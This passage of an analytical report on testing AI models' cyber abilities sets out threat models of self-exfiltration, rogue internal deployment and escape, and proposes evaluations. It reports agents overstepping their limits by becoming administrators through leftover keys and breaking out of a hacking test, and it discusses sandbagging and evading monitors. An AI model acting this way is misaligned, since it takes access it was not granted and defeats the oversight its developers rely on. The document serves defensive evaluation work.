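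The reporting template that Delaney and colleagues propose has a similar gap. For human insiders, it lists hacking benchmarks among the evidence of what they could do with a model's help. For a model acting on its own, the summary table lists general capability benchmarks, software engineering tests and assessments of covert reasoning, but doesn't mention hacking by name. The table also lists permissions, monitoring and security testing under "opportunity". A developer could complete the template and still leave out the most relevant experiment, in which the model tries to use its actual permissions to gain more permissions.

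### Matching the test to the threat

The four threats below need different tests, even if the same model is involved in all of them.

| Threat | Closest existing test | What it misses | What to measure instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state uses AI to steal the weights | Zero Energy | The break-in from outside, a responding security team, recruited staff | What an expert team achieves with and without the model, starting outside a defended copy of the developer's network |
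| Self-exfiltration | AISI's exercise on its own platform for the inside part, RepliBench for the outside part | The developer's real protections, upload limits and the cost of staying on outside hardware | Whether an agent with its normal permissions can reach a dummy weights file in a copy of the developer's systems and move it past the usual limits |
| Rogue internal deployment | AISI's exercise on its own platform | Starting a copy of a model and keeping it running while staff look for unexplained use of chips | Whether the agent can start an unapproved job in that copy of the systems, and how long staff take to find it |
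| Attacks on third parties after an escape | Zero Energy, or The Last Ones for weak targets | The break-in, active defenders, the cost of computing time | Success from outside against many ordinary networks, with only the hardware an escaped model could plausibly get |

For theft by a state, a model's score when working alone is a weak guide because the state already has skilled hackers. The important figure is how much the model adds to what those hackers can do. Defenders may also gain from AI, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that tests of attack alone leave this out. A fair test would give the model to both attackers and defenders.

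For the two inside threats, the test copy of the developer's systems has to include the real systems' clutter, such as leftover keys. Keys like these helped OpenAI's agents become administrators in July. A freshly built copy of its network would have lacked them, and so would have looked safer than the real one. The test should also let many agents share what they find, if the developer's real agents could do so.

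Ideally, researchers would run the same model against the same network from outside and from inside, and compare the success rates. The difference would directly measure how much access lowers the bar, which the security professionals in Dean's poll had to guess. AISI plans something close to this. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will have one starting position outside the network and one inside, though an inside start without an account would still give the model less access than an agent working inside its developer has.

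A developer also needs many runs before failures are reassuring. Even if the attempts are independent, ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 100 failures the upper limit is about 3 per cent, which is still high for a company that runs thousands of agents.

A failed test is even less reassuring if the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers need independent evidence that the model was trying, such as strong performance on similar tasks where it had no motive to hide its ability.

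Realistic tests also carry risks. OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test, and Slater told Axios that models his company tests try to escape into the cloud systems they run on. AISI kept its staging copy completely separate from the real platform, but any flaw an agent finds in a faithful copy can probably be exploited in the original too. The developer therefore has to fix those flaws before it gives the same model an account on the real systems.

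### False reassurance and false alarm

Suppose a company uses a state-level hacking test to decide whether its internal agents are dangerous. Let *B* be the skill needed to pass that test, *s* the model's skill, and *b*(*a*, *d*) the bar the agent actually faces, given its access *a* and the company's defences *d*. The test misleads the company in two cases:

- False reassurance: *b*(*a*, *d*) ≤ *s* < *B*. The model fails the test but could succeed inside.
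- False alarm: *B* ≤ *s* < *b*(*a*, *d*). The model passes the test but could not succeed with the access it has.

An agent on a research machine that stores the weights may be able to start an unmonitored copy with a few lines of ordinary code. Even if it failed Zero Energy every time, its developer would learn nothing about that risk. GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial example from outside the developer. It failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on it. Those agents had access to exposed credentials and hundreds of collaborators, which the range didn't provide.

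A model that only answers written questions and has no tools can't hack a network it can't reach, so solving Zero Energy isn't enough to make it a threat to its own weights. It might still persuade somebody to give it access. An agent that works only on a customer's laptop is in a similar position.

A false alarm may lead the developer to delay harmless work or spend its security team's time on the wrong agents. It may also keep a useful tool from defenders. After the July breach, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS.

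The alarm is false only as a claim about the model's danger to its developer. A model that is good at hacking but has little access can still help criminals attack somebody else, so the developer may have good reason to restrict who uses it. Its access can also grow, and a model that was safe because it had no tools may no longer be safe once an engineer connects it to a terminal.

Wrongly concluding that a model is safe is usually a worse mistake than restricting it unnecessarily, because a developer can lift a restriction but can't recall weights that have left its systems. When staff don't know exactly what an agent's account can do, they should assume it can do more than they intended. Someone can check whether a model can reach the weights from a research agent's account, and rating the model's hacking ability below state level doesn't settle that question.

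### If models soon pass every bar

These distinctions would matter less if models were about to clear every bar. Zero Energy makes that look more plausible than it did a year earlier. Engadget quotes AISI's chief executive as saying after the Astra results, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Haigh expects openly available models to have comparable hacking skills during 2027.

But models don't clear all the bars at once. A model that can misuse generous permissions may still be well short of breaking in from outside, and its developer has to manage it in the meantime. As a rough illustration, suppose the outside task is ten times as long as the inside one. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated before Mythos Preview, models would clear the inside bar nearly 16 months before the outside one. A company that tests only against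 the outside bar would wrongly believe during those months that its agents weren't yet good enough to be dangerous.

A developer can't reduce the skill of a model it wants to use for difficult engineering, but it can raise the bars by removing a permission, tightening an upload limit or requiring a person to approve a copy. A model that passes every test against one set of defences may therefore fail against another. Irregular's results against fully hardened targets suggest that strong defences still worked against GPT-6 Astra, at least in that test.

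An AI attacking its developer from inside also has to avoid detection. Success on Irregular's evasion tasks hardly changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If that pattern lasts, a developer with good monitoring could still stop a model that is better than the developer at finding flaws, provided somebody acts on the alerts. But two models are weak evidence of a pattern, and evasion could improve as suddenly as network attacks did.

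Once every new model solves every cyber range, another perfect score won't help a developer decide which agents to trust with which accounts. The developer would then learn more by having staff start an unapproved job on the cluster, without warning the security team, and timing how long the team takes to find it.
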